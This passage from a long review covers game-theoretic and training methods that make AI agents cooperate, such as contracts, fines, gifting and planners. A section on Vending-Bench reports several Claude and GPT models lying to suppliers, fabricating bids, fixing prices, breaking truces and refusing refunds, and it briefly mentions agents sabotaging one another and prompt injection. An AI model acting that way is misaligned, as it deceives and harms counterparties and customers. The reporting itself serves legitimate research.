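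In Escape Room, one of the three test worlds, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If three of the five agents pull at once, a door opens and each agent standing at it earns 10. The best possible total is 17, when three agents pull and the other two escape. Selfish learners never pull the lever, but the best self-referenced learners reached 17, as did agents that could read the true rewards.

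The total number of apples collected in Clean Up doesn't show how evenly the agents shared the apples and the cleaning. Benevolent agents with access to the true rewards produced the most, 1,530 apples among five agents, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents using their own estimates of the rewards produced about 12% fewer apples, and each took roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

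More surprisingly, inequity-averse agents in this world did better with estimates of others' rewards than with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards hinder these agents because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating. These agents had no look-ahead, though, so the difference may be due as much to foresight as to whose rewards an agent can see.

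Results in Commons Harvest were less favourable. Benevolent agents using estimates collected twice the selfish learners' total, but those with the true rewards collected even more, and nearly all of that went to one agent. Inequity-averse agents with the true rewards averaged a total of −1,935, because they either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the victim lost 50 points with each hit.

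The method still depends partly on other agents' cooperation. During training, each agent receives everything the others observe and do, which a rival company would be unlikely to share either. When the researchers limited each agent's view to part of the map, inequity aversion stopped working because the look-ahead was inaccurate for positions seen from another agent's limited view. Benevolence in the training update still worked, but it fell further behind the true-reward agents as groups grew.

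In the main experiments, every agent also valued the same events equally. When two of five agents valued apples at 2 points instead of 1, the estimates still produced a more even division than the true rewards did. No version gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. For now, the technique looks most useful to someone who trains many similar agents.

### Altruism and fairness in one formula

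A benevolent agent may accept a very unequal result, and a fair-minded one may be content when everybody is equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two concerns. The paper went online in July 2026, but its format dates it to a 2022 conference, and its baselines are correspondingly old. For two agents with positive rewards, the formula is

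u = [α × (own reward)^ρ + (1 − α) × (other's reward)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it minds inequality. Suppose two agents share 10 points and α is 0.5. With ρ at 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and a split of 9 and 1 is worth 5, the same as an equal split. With ρ at 0.2, the equal split is still worth 5 but the unequal one only about 3.4. (Wei and colleagues write that an agent with ρ = 0 ignores inequality. By their own formula, that happens at ρ = 1.)

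The agents apply the formula to expected future rewards, so an agent working now for a later benefit is not counted as poor. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where half of the attempts to clean failed. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. The pairs earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.12 for selfish ones.

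Agents that each received the average of both agents' rewards had no selfish incentive, but they still did not learn the best arrangement. In every run, one agent did all the cleaning and the other did none, and they earned only 0.18 per step.

When the researchers varied the weights, more altruism led to more cleaning, but equality fell sharply when agents cared almost exclusively about the other agent. More concern for fairness spread the work more evenly without increasing the total. Fairness had little effect in the orchard game, because two agents can take equal shares and still strip the orchard. That last comparison between methods used only one random seed, and most of the experiments had only two agents, so they give little guidance for a large system.

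### Shaping what others learn

Opponent shaping leaves an agent self-interested but makes it take account of how its behaviour changes what others learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness or LOLA, in 2018. Suppose agents A and B play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Write θ for the numbers that define an agent's policy and V for its expected total reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ_A to raise V_A while treating B's policy as fixed. A LOLA learner goes further:

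1. It predicts B's next learning step, a small change in θ_B in the direction that raises V_B.
2. It calculates its own reward after that step, V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇V_B), where η is the size of the step and ∇V_B is the direction that helps B most.
3. It adjusts θ_A to raise this later reward, counting the effect of θ_A on the step B will take.

If A cooperates only after B has cooperated, B earns more by cooperating more often, so B's next learning update benefits A. An ordinary learner ignores this effect on B's learning and may learn to defect. LOLA accounts for the effect, but it still raises only A's own reward, and A may do just as well by teaching B to accept an unequal deal.

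Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment, a later method from this family. They reported that the models achieved higher joint payoffs and resisted exploitation by greedy partners, so the approach is no longer limited to tiny networks.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that these methods often assume the other agent is an ordinary learner. If B is also trying to shape A, A's prediction in the first step is wrong, because B's next move depends on B's prediction of A, which depends on A's prediction of B, and so on without end.

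They propose that an agent predict its own future actions along with everything else it will observe. The agent then treats itself as part of the world it is predicting, so what it learns about itself becomes evidence about agents that resemble it. For example, suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields p + 4(1 − p), so cooperation is better when p is above two-thirds. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1.

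In classical game theory, this reasoning fails because A's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and A gains by defecting whatever the copy does. Philosophers call the first view evidential decision theory and the classical view causal decision theory, and they still disagree about which is rational. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict.

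They prove that their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including beliefs about how similar it is to the others. The proof assumes that the possibilities each agent considers include the true one. The result doesn't guarantee cooperation, because an agent that believes the others are unlike it may still defect. The most general version also starts by assigning a probability to every computable universe, and no real computer could work through them all.

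Evidence from current models is mixed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found less cooperation when prompts stressed the differences between players, which fits the theory. But the agents that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's code-migration experiment were exact copies. They did not know this at the start, and similarity is of limited help when copies have conflicting orders.

### Does training in isolation make agents uncooperative?

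Most companies still train models largely with things that do not react, such as text, a frozen reward model or a fixed benchmark. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that greater capability will not make up for this. Such training assumes that the world does not depend on what the agent does, that deployment will resemble the past, and that other agents can be predicted as if they did not respond. These assumptions fail when people, institutions and other programs adapt to the new system.

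Trivedi and colleagues call the result self-undermining. When a system exploits a pattern harder, others have more reason to change their behaviour, and the pattern disappears sooner. In their example, restaurant-booking agents learn to make phantom reservations. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables and people who cannot get a meal, although every agent has met its objective. A more capable system would exploit the pattern faster and provoke a stronger reaction.

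That mechanism fits the restaurants better than a public goods game. In the simple model of users who copy one another, selfish users earned less as their numbers grew, but none ever had a reason to switch back. A selfish agent that foresaw this would still defect, so the failure does not depend on a gap between training and deployment.

The link between isolated training and selfish behaviour is also weaker than the title implies. Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy through training alongside other learners, and the agents in Gathering became aggressive in the same way. Training with adaptive partners can therefore remove cooperation as well as teach it, depending on what the agents are rewarded for.

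Trivedi and colleagues want researchers to go beyond such practice by designing institutions along with agents and preserving people's ability to decide for themselves. They also define cooperation as the process by which a whole society settles on good equilibria, and under that definition, work on a single agent could never guarantee it. Their warning is therefore sound, but their thesis is hard to refute. A fairer test would be to train one model with fixed partners and another with adaptive partners, using the same reward, and then compare how they behave with unfamiliar partners.

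### Moral rewards and instructions

Developers can also put a moral principle directly into a language model's reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a small model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on two ethical traditions. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological, or duty-based, reward penalised the model for defecting against a player that had just cooperated.

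With the payoffs above, a utilitarian agent facing a cooperator gets a reward of 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it should cooperate every time, even with a partner that never does. The duty forbids only defecting against a cooperator, so the agent can still defect against a defector. Choosing between the two is like choosing between a weighted sum and inequity aversion, where a developer also has to decide how an agent should treat defectors.

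In one study, moral rewards made a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other small games. It is much less clear whether it would carry over to practical tasks such as negotiating a phone bill.

Prompting costs less than training, and a few words can greatly change how often a model's strategies cooperate, but whoever writes the prompt can later change it. The effects of training persist when the prompt changes, though they can include unintended behavior.

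### Removing the training that taught a model to cheat

In one commercial model, we can compare such habits before and after a change in training, which is rarely possible. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, runs a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Typically, four models each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year and are scored on their own profit. They compete for the same customers, see one another's prices and stock, and can trade or send private emails. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) draws on 2,583 such emails from 20 runs with 13 models.

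Earlier Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in this simulation. Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed this on two parts of the models' training, one specific to business and one meant to make them resist hostile agents. He writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both parts out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports his claim about lying. The company found no instance of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Cartels became less frequent but did not disappear. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether an agreement counted as collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

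Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, describes a similar trade-off. Opus 4.8 was markedly more honest in agentic settings than earlier models, but without added safeguards it was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to manipulate with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an agent reads. One might expect this after removing training against hostile agents, but it doesn't prove that the removal was the cause. Opus 4.8 may differ from its predecessor in many other ways, and the attribution rests on Anthropic's own account as Anderson relays it.

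The better-behaved model, Opus 4.8, also made less money than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high from other suppliers. Some of these losses had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 did much better with a lower reasoning setting, and Andon Labs suspects that very long reasoning had used up its working memory. GPT-5.5 paid all the refunds that Opus 4.7 withheld and still earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

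There was already reason to doubt that the improvement would last, because Andon Labs judged that Opus 4.8 usually declined unethical actions to avoid penalties, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. Then, in June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 used the old tactics again, inventing a competing offer to pressure a supplier. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

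TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that by August, Claude Opus 5 had set a Vending-Bench record while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refund requests. We cannot tell whether these relapses support or undermine Anthropic's explanation without knowing whether it had restored the omitted training. Either way, customers cannot assume that the next model will be as restrained as the last.

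### Partners that exploit and rivals that outcompete

A common objection to cooperative agents is that others will take advantage of them, and Opus 4.8's losses to swindlers are an example. OpenAI's o1 also took advantage of GPT-4o in mixed groups. Agents that collude can also exploit each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

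The usual way to protect a cooperative agent from exploitation is to make its cooperation conditional, as inequity aversion, the duty not to betray a cooperator and opponent shaping all do to some extent. But conditions can also stop cooperation from starting, for example when every player waits for the others to contribute first. An operator who controls all the agents can safely make them more generous than an operator whose agents deal with strangers.

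The imitation simulation by Willis and colleagues suggests that, in large groups, a developer who gets the balance right may still lose customers to a more ruthless product. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) models populations of people and AI agents, and finds that the kind of agent that produces the most cooperation depends on how strongly people favour successful behaviour. Agents that help everyone produced more cooperation when people favoured it only weakly, and agents that help selectively produced more when people favoured it strongly.

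*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) reports a related result for bargaining between proposers and receivers. AI receivers consistently moved the simulated people in both roles towards fairness. AI proposers influenced other proposers at most, and nobody under strong selection. A plausible reason is that a receiver can punish an unfair offer by refusing it, while a fair proposer only gives the receiver a good deal. Both studies are mathematical models of people, so a company cannot use them to predict how quickly its own customers would leave.

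### Owners who set their agents' behaviour

An owner may override whatever a developer builds into an agent. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) tests this case and two alternatives. Adami's group at Michigan State University studies how cooperation evolves. In the simulations, each human player is a program with some probability of cooperating, and programs that earn more leave more descendants. AI agents replace a share ρ of the players around each human player. The researchers ran each condition 100 times and examined the players after 10,000 generations, according to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*.

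Under the first policy, a regulator made every AI agent cooperate. Total cooperation rose in proportion to the number of AI agents, but the human players did not become more cooperative. The payoff table for the four-player game shows why. Adding reliable contributors moves a player down the table without changing the player's best choice.

The second policy let each player set how often the AI agents around it cooperated. The players evolved to make those agents cooperate but to defect themselves. They were no more selfish than before, and the agents' contributions still enlarged the pool, so The Brighter Side of News exaggerates when it says that this policy "backfired".

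Exploitation also takes unusually little from the player in this model, because the AI agents contribute their own resources, not those of the player who controls them. A real assistant spends its owner's money or time, so the owner would have a reason to make it defect as well, and the pool would then lose even the agents' contributions.

Under the third policy the AI agents imitated the player at the centre of the group, cooperating if that player cooperated and defecting if it defected. This did change the players. In a group of k + 1 with a multiplier of r, a player who contributes now brings along ρk imitators on average, so the pool grows by 1 + ρk units instead of one. The player gets back r(1 + ρk) ÷ (k + 1) for a cost of 1, and contributing pays when

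r ≥ (k + 1) ÷ (ρk + 1).

With no imitators, the multiplier must be at least as large as the number of players for a contributor to break even. If everyone else imitates, any multiplier of 1 or more is enough, which removes the dilemma. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 2, one of the other three players must imitate. The two contributions then become 4, each player receives 1, and the contributor breaks even. In a group of 64 with the same multiplier, 31 of the other 63 would have to imitate. The simulated players began to cooperate near the threshold predicted by the formula.

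Imitation works here because the agents know the central player's choice perfectly and respond within the same round. Real agents would have to infer that choice from past behaviour and would sometimes be wrong. It is also unclear whom an agent should copy when two people in its group behave differently. The model avoids this problem by having only one central player at a time.

The policy also leaves the owner with a temptation to switch imitation off. An imitating agent in the four-player game loses 0.5 each time it copies another player's decision to contribute, so an owner who bore that loss would earn more, at least in a single round, without imitation. Hintze and Adami treat imitation as something regulators could require, and few owners would have a reason to adopt it otherwise.

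## Changing the game: payments, binding contracts and limits on what agents may do

The main argument for leaving agents selfish and changing the rules around them is that an owner has little reason to switch off an agent's cooperation if cooperating earns the agent the most. Moral training and public-spirited prompts help only where developers and users choose to apply them, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, whereas a system's rules cover every agent that uses the system. Willis and colleagues (2023) also object to training agents to care about others because it often leaves the source of the extra reward unexplained.

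### What the designer must know and enforce

In mechanism design, the designer decides what outcome the group should reach, assumes that every agent will act in its own interest, and looks for payments or restrictions that make the desired choice the selfish one too. A congestion charge, for example, works even on drivers who don't care about other people's journeys.

To set such a charge, the designer must know at least roughly what an agent gains by defecting. Someone must also be able to see who defected, and to collect the money or block the action. If agents are free to leave, the rules must make them better off staying. The operator of a flooded job queue can count each account's requests and suspend the account, but usually has no idea how much any job is worth to its owner.

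That ignorance limits what any set of rules can achieve. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which no mechanism can simultaneously guarantee the highest total welfare, payments that balance without outside money, voluntary participation, and behaviour that forms an equilibrium. The original theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what the goods are worth to them. Either can gain by misstating that value, so some worthwhile deals fall through. This obstacle disappears when everyone's payoffs are public, as in the four-player public goods game.

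### A fine in the four-player game

With a multiplier of 2, an agent in that game gains 0.5 by keeping its unit, whatever the others do. Suppose all four agents sign a contract under which anyone who keeps pays a fine of 0.6, and the other three split it, getting 0.2 each. The payoffs become:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
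| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Contributing now earns 0.1 more than not contributing in every row, and any fine above 0.5 would also make contributing the better choice. An agent receives its share of the others' fines whichever choice it makes, so only its own fine affects which choice earns more. The payments sum to zero across the group, and when all four agents contribute, nobody pays a fine.

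Each agent prefers this contract to none, because it gets 2 with the contract and 1 without. But it would get 2.5 if only the other three signed and contributed. The contract should therefore take effect only if everyone signs, so that an agent that refuses ends up with 1. An operator can get the same result by requiring agents to accept the contract before giving them access. Neither method works against the crawlers that overloaded SourceHut, because their owners never agreed to anything and a botnet hides who they are.

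A fine of 0.6 is enough if every defection is detected. If monitoring catches only half of them, the fine costs a defector 0.3 on average, less than the 0.5 it gains, so defecting is profitable again. The fine must then exceed 1, and in general it must exceed 0.5 ÷ p, where p is the probability of detection. At p = 0.1 the threshold is 5, twice the most any player can earn in a round, so the operator might never be able to collect the fine without taking a deposit first.

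Mistaken fines also raise the threshold, because they make contributing less attractive. If the monitor fines non-contributors with probability p and contributors with probability q, the fine must exceed 0.5 ÷ (p − q). When p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the threshold is 1.25.

It also matters who receives the fines. A fine of 0.6 makes everyone contribute, so an operator that keeps the fines earns nothing. A fine of 0.49 deters nobody and brings the operator 1.96 per round, leaving each agent with 0.51. An operator that wanted revenue and couldn't charge for access would therefore choose the lower fine. Sharing the fines among the agents removes this incentive, but if the agents themselves supply the evidence, each would gain 0.2 by falsely accusing a neighbour.

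### Formal contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, turned the idea of a contract into a general method for agents trained by reinforcement. The agents go through three stages:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which sets payments between agents for each combination of state and actions. It may also include a payment on signing. All the payments must add up to zero.
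2. Every agent accepts or refuses, and a single refusal cancels the contract.
3. The agents play the original Markov game. If the contract is in force, it changes their rewards automatically, but they remain free to take any action.

In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the partner does, so a fine of 1.5 for defecting, paid to the partner, makes cooperating the dominant action. They also prove that in far more complicated games, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total welfare if the range of possible contracts is wide enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs, at any state of the game, including states the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as an agent threatening never to clean the river, even under a contract that pays it well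 to do so.

The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than having none, and the proposer keeps the rest, so it does best by making the total payoff as large as possible. In the four-player game, each agent gets 1 without a contract. The proposer can combine the fine with a signing fee of 1 from each of the others. Everyone then contributes and receives 2, and the fees leave the other three with 1 each and the proposer with 5. Total welfare doubles from 4 to 8, and the proposer gets the entire increase.

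Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. They suggest limiting the size of payments, though that may reduce total welfare. Letting agents take turns as proposer doesn't solve the problem either, because the theorem no longer holds once two or more agents can propose. An agent may then use its own contract to steer the system towards states where it would do well without a deal, so that the next proposer has to offer it more.

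The theorem has other demanding assumptions. Every agent must see the full state, and the contract must be able to respond to everybody's actions, unless the next state always reveals who departed from the plan. Payments may also have to be very large. The theorem's contracts allow payments of up to R ÷ (1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the weight on later rewards. This limit is 100 if R is 1 and γ is 0.99. The theorem also assumes that nobody can break the contract, because it changes the rewards directly, whereas a company that signed a real contract could refuse to pay.

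Agreement may fail even if all these assumptions hold. Tewolde and colleagues note that under their version of contracts, it is still an equilibrium for every agent to refuse the contract and then defect, because an agent that expects the others to refuse changes nothing by accepting. The same seems true of Christoffersen and colleagues' second stage when the agents answer at the same time, so their theorem presumably needs agents to accept a beneficial contract even when they expect others to refuse.

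### What the contract experiments found

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Four were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.2, and simplified versions of Clean Up and the orchard game. In the fifth, Emergency Merge, slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 points for every step of delay, while each car loses 1. The cars gain nothing by holding back, so the ambulance has to pay them to do so.

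The researchers designed the contracts by hand and let the agents propose only one number. In Clean Up, it was the payment, up to 0.2, for each piece of waste removed. In the orchard, it was the fine, up to 10, for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby.

A standard learning algorithm did well with contracts in the simpler games but not in the larger versions of Clean Up and the orchard. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that agents respond badly to every contract early in training, so the proposer gets a poor idea of which ones are worth offering. They therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept.

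With this change, the groups in the three more complex games nearly always earned at least as much as a single controller directing all the agents, and far more than agents trained selfishly. The exception was the two-agent orchard, where selfish training did best because the agents had plenty of room and faced hardly any dilemma.

The comparison makes the contracts look somewhat better than they are. A single controller has to search through combinations of actions, whose number multiplies with every added agent, so beating it doesn't mean reaching the best possible result. The second part of training also consulted only two of the non-proposing agents about each contract. In a group of eight, five agents therefore had no say on each contract, so the experiments are weak evidence that large groups will agree unanimously. *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with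 Formal Contracting* (Christoffersen, 2024) leaves larger groups to future work.

### Contracts written by language models

Language models can draft their own contracts, so nobody has to reduce the terms to one number. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with their six models and four dilemmas. Each player drafted a contract, and then every player could vote for any number of the drafts. The players could accept or reject the winning draft before they made their moves.

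Contracts recovered about 80% of the difference between universal defection and full cooperation, compared with 7% when the same models played without any mechanism. In the public goods game, 94% of the draft contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the Trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, most models' drafts succeeded only 50–67% of the time. But the group uses only one draft, so one competent drafter is often enough.

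The models shared the gains unequally. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. A score above 1 means that a player earned more than its share of full cooperation, either through the contract's payments or because a partner cooperated too readily. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, though this mostly stopped lowering its payoff once simulated selection had reduced the number of models that occasionally defected.

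GPT-4o and a small Qwen model failed to coordinate reliably in Stag Hunt even with contracts, so weaker models may find contracts too complicated. The study ran each combination of players only three times, so its averages are more reliable than its results for any single combination.

The larger obstacle outside the laboratory is that agents often cannot transfer payoffs to each other. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object with sentimental value, which would be worth less to anyone else. Similarly, an assistant that saves its user an hour can't give twenty minutes of it to another agent. It would have to pay money instead, which requires the user's permission and a monetary value for the hour. In a simulator, the contract subtracts the payment from the reward that the agent learns to maximise. A deployed language model has no such reward to subtract from, so its principal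 pays, and the payment affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent takes account of its principal's costs.

### Sharing, gifts and learned incentives

Contracts are only one way to change what selfishness pays. The alternatives differ mainly in who pays and how much someone has to observe.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Formal contract | Whoever the contract names | The states and actions it mentions |
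| Reward exchange | Every agent, at a fixed rate | Every agent's reward |
| Gifts | The giver, whenever it chooses | The behaviour it wants to reward |
| Learned incentives | The giver, by a rule it learns | Others' actions and how they learn |
| D3C | Agents that take on part of another's loss | Every agent's loss |
| Adaptive tax | Whoever the planner taxes | The taxed activity |
| Restriction | Nobody, though some agents lose options | The state of the system |

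Reward exchange, in which agents keep a fixed share of their rewards and pass on the rest, can be a standing commitment as well as a measure. Willis and colleagues (2023) consider it simpler than a contract because agents decide only once, before play begins, and don't have to specify a payment for every action in every state. They leave open how to enforce the commitment, but mention reputation and legal contracts as possibilities.

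Reward exchange is vulnerable to misreporting because agents have to report what they earn. An agent that keeps a share s of its reward gains 1 − s for each unit it hides. In the four-player game, where each agent can keep half, hiding a unit gains it 0.5. In a group of 64 with the same multiplier, agents can keep only 3%, so hiding a unit gains 0.97. Reward exchange is therefore most vulnerable in the settings that need the most sharing. A fine for not contributing avoids this problem if the operator can see contributions directly.

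Gifts require no agreement. An agent gets an extra action that gives some of its reward to another agent. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that such gifts do not change behaviour at the Nash equilibria of one-shot games. A selfish player has no reason to reward a choice that another player has already made, and the other player knows this. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that even binding promises fail to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player makes its own without the other's consent.

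In Stag Hunt, gifting helped learners reach the cooperative equilibrium from more starting points, though the benefit depended on how risky it was to cooperate alone.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses a problem that makes it hard for agents to learn to give gifts. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many rounds of training, and by then an ordinary learner can't connect the change with the gift. In the paper's method, each agent has a separate incentive function that takes the other agents' actions as input and sets a payment for each of them. The agent works out how its payments changed the recipients' learning and how that in turn changed its own reward, then adjusts the payments, taking their cost into account.

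This is opponent shaping done by paying other agents rather than through moves in the game. An agent without access to the others' internal settings must observe or estimate their actions, observations and rewards. The method worked well in small groups. In small versions of Escape Room, the lever-and-door game, the agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 points for two players and 8 for three. In two-player Clean Up, one agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner.

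But the same method can exploit a partner. When Yang and colleagues paired their agent with an ordinary learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent paid the learner to cooperate while defecting itself. Their agents also could not refuse payments.

Chelărescu (2021) measured this harm in a University of Edinburgh master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. He counted an agent as exploited if it earned less, including payments, than it would have by learning independently. He cut the prize for leaving the Escape Room from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners stayed where they were and got 0. With learned incentives, one agent paid the other to pull the lever until pulling it became a habit, then stopped paying, and the second agent kept losing points.

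Chelărescu next let agents reject payments. This stopped the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to standing still. But his game was a hard test. An agent loses 1 by pulling the lever and the prize is 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves neither agent worse off. A prize of 10 would allow a much wider range of acceptable payments, but he did not test rejection in that version.

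The giver can also lose. In Chelărescu's Clean Up experiment, the cleaner finished with 100 points and the agent paying it finished with −60, while independent learners earned about 5 each. Yang and colleagues had reported how many apples their agents collected, which leaves out the giver's payments.

Gemp and colleagues' method, D3C, lets agents learn how far to share one another's losses. In one example, an agent bears 90% of its own loss, 30% of a second agent's and 50% of a third's. Each agent starts out fully selfish, then tries a small change in how it spreads its loss and keeps to it for a random number of training steps. If its loss goes up, it moves the shares in the opposite direction.

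Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy that each agent can estimate as it learns. They report better results for individuals and groups in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a traffic network and several simulated worlds. They guarantee only that the shares add up to the whole loss, so none of it disappears or is counted twice. Each agent also decides where its own loss goes, and others bear part of it without having agreed to it.

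Yang and colleagues' method and D3C, both from 2020, were developed for small learning agents and need many rounds of training in which the agents adjust to one another. Later work with language models has focused on agreements that the models can read and on planners that set rules for them.

### Planners that tax or restrict

A planner is a party outside the game that changes the rules as it watches the agents respond. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the planner is a language model that sets income tax rates for a simulated population of workers. Each worker is also a language model. It has its own persona, and its skills are drawn to match American survey data. It reads a history of past events and decides how much to work. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because the planner moves first and the workers respond.

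The planner has to keep adjusting because a standard formula for the best tax rate takes as an input how strongly people cut back their work when taxes rise, and that response changes with the tax. A planner in the public goods game could similarly find a fine that works by raising it in steps of 0.1 until agents began to contribute, at 0.6. The approach is less reliable with subsidies, since an agent willing to contribute for 0.6 could hold out for more.

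*LLM Economist* assumes that the planner wants to maximise social welfare. It measures welfare by dividing each worker's utility by what appears to be that worker's income and adding up the results, which gives poorer workers more weight. This weighting is defensible, but the planner chooses it on everyone's behalf.

Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, prefers not to use payments, because using them means assuming that rewards are comparable between agents and that the planner never runs out of money. Building cooperation into the agents is also difficult, because the planner must be able to alter them and they must want to cooperate. His planner only watches the system and removes some of the agents' options.

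Closing a road can speed up traffic, an effect called Braess's paradox. Suppose 100 drivers can take either of two routes, each made up of a narrow road and a wide one. A narrow road takes one minute for every five cars on it, and a wide road always takes 25 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, everyone needs 10 + 25 = 35 minutes. Now suppose a shortcut that takes no time joins the two narrow roads. Each driver saves time by using it, so all 100 end up on both narrow roads and need 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. No driver gains by switching back alone, because that would take 45 minutes, but closing the shortcut would return everyone to 35.

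Oesterle's planners learn which of the agents' options to remove. In experiments that include traffic networks, he reports significantly higher social welfare with these restrictions than without them. For an operator, the most obvious equivalent is a rate limit, such as a cap on how often each agent in the job queue may request a slot.

Restrictions work best when the banned option does harm no matter which agent uses it. They work less well when the group needs some agents to defect, as in the collective risk game, where any further contribution is wasted once half the group has contributed. They can also hurt agents that did nothing wrong, as SourceHut's blocks on whole cloud providers did. Agents can voluntarily give up certain strategies in advance, but Willis and colleagues (2023) note that this cannot resolve every social dilemma.

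A planner that can close roads may close the wrong ones, since it may not be trying to increase social welfare. Oesterle uses the term "governance utility" for whatever the planner tries to increase. A marketplace that earns commission could use the same method to remove the options that let buyers and sellers avoid paying it. The agents' operators would have to examine the planner's objective, because higher efficiency by the planner's own measure would be little evidence of who benefited.

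### Whether language models respond to the new payoffs

All these methods assume that agents notice how their actions affect their payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) gives some reason to doubt that language models do. It tested them in a collective-risk game with scripted partners whose play made every contribution a loss. None of the models switched to contributing nothing, which would have been the best response, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

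The models in Tewolde and colleagues' study were told to maximise their own points, and they behaved much more as the theory predicts. They often gave their own benefit as a reason for cooperating under a contract. A fine that works on models with such instructions may have little effect on models that cooperate or defect out of habit.

An operator can test this by running the four-player game with a fine of 0.4 in some trials and 0.6 in others. Agents that respond to payoffs should keep their units when the fine is 0.4 and contribute them when it is 0.6. If they contribute equally often in both, the fine isn't causing their cooperation, which may not continue if the model is changed.

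## Using repetition, reputation, mediators and sanctions to make cooperation pay

Fines and contracts need someone to collect money from a defector. Agents that will meet again can do without a collector, because they can stop cooperating with anyone who has defected. Agents that rarely meet twice can check a record of one another's past conduct, let a third party choose their move, or give up some of their own payoff to punish a defector directly. These methods don't make the agents less selfish. They depend heavily on what the agents can observe about one another, and language models often use that information badly.

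### When repetition is enough

Suppose four players repeat the public goods game with a multiplier of 2 and no known last round. Under a strategy called grim trigger, each player contributes until someone defects, then keeps their units in every later round.

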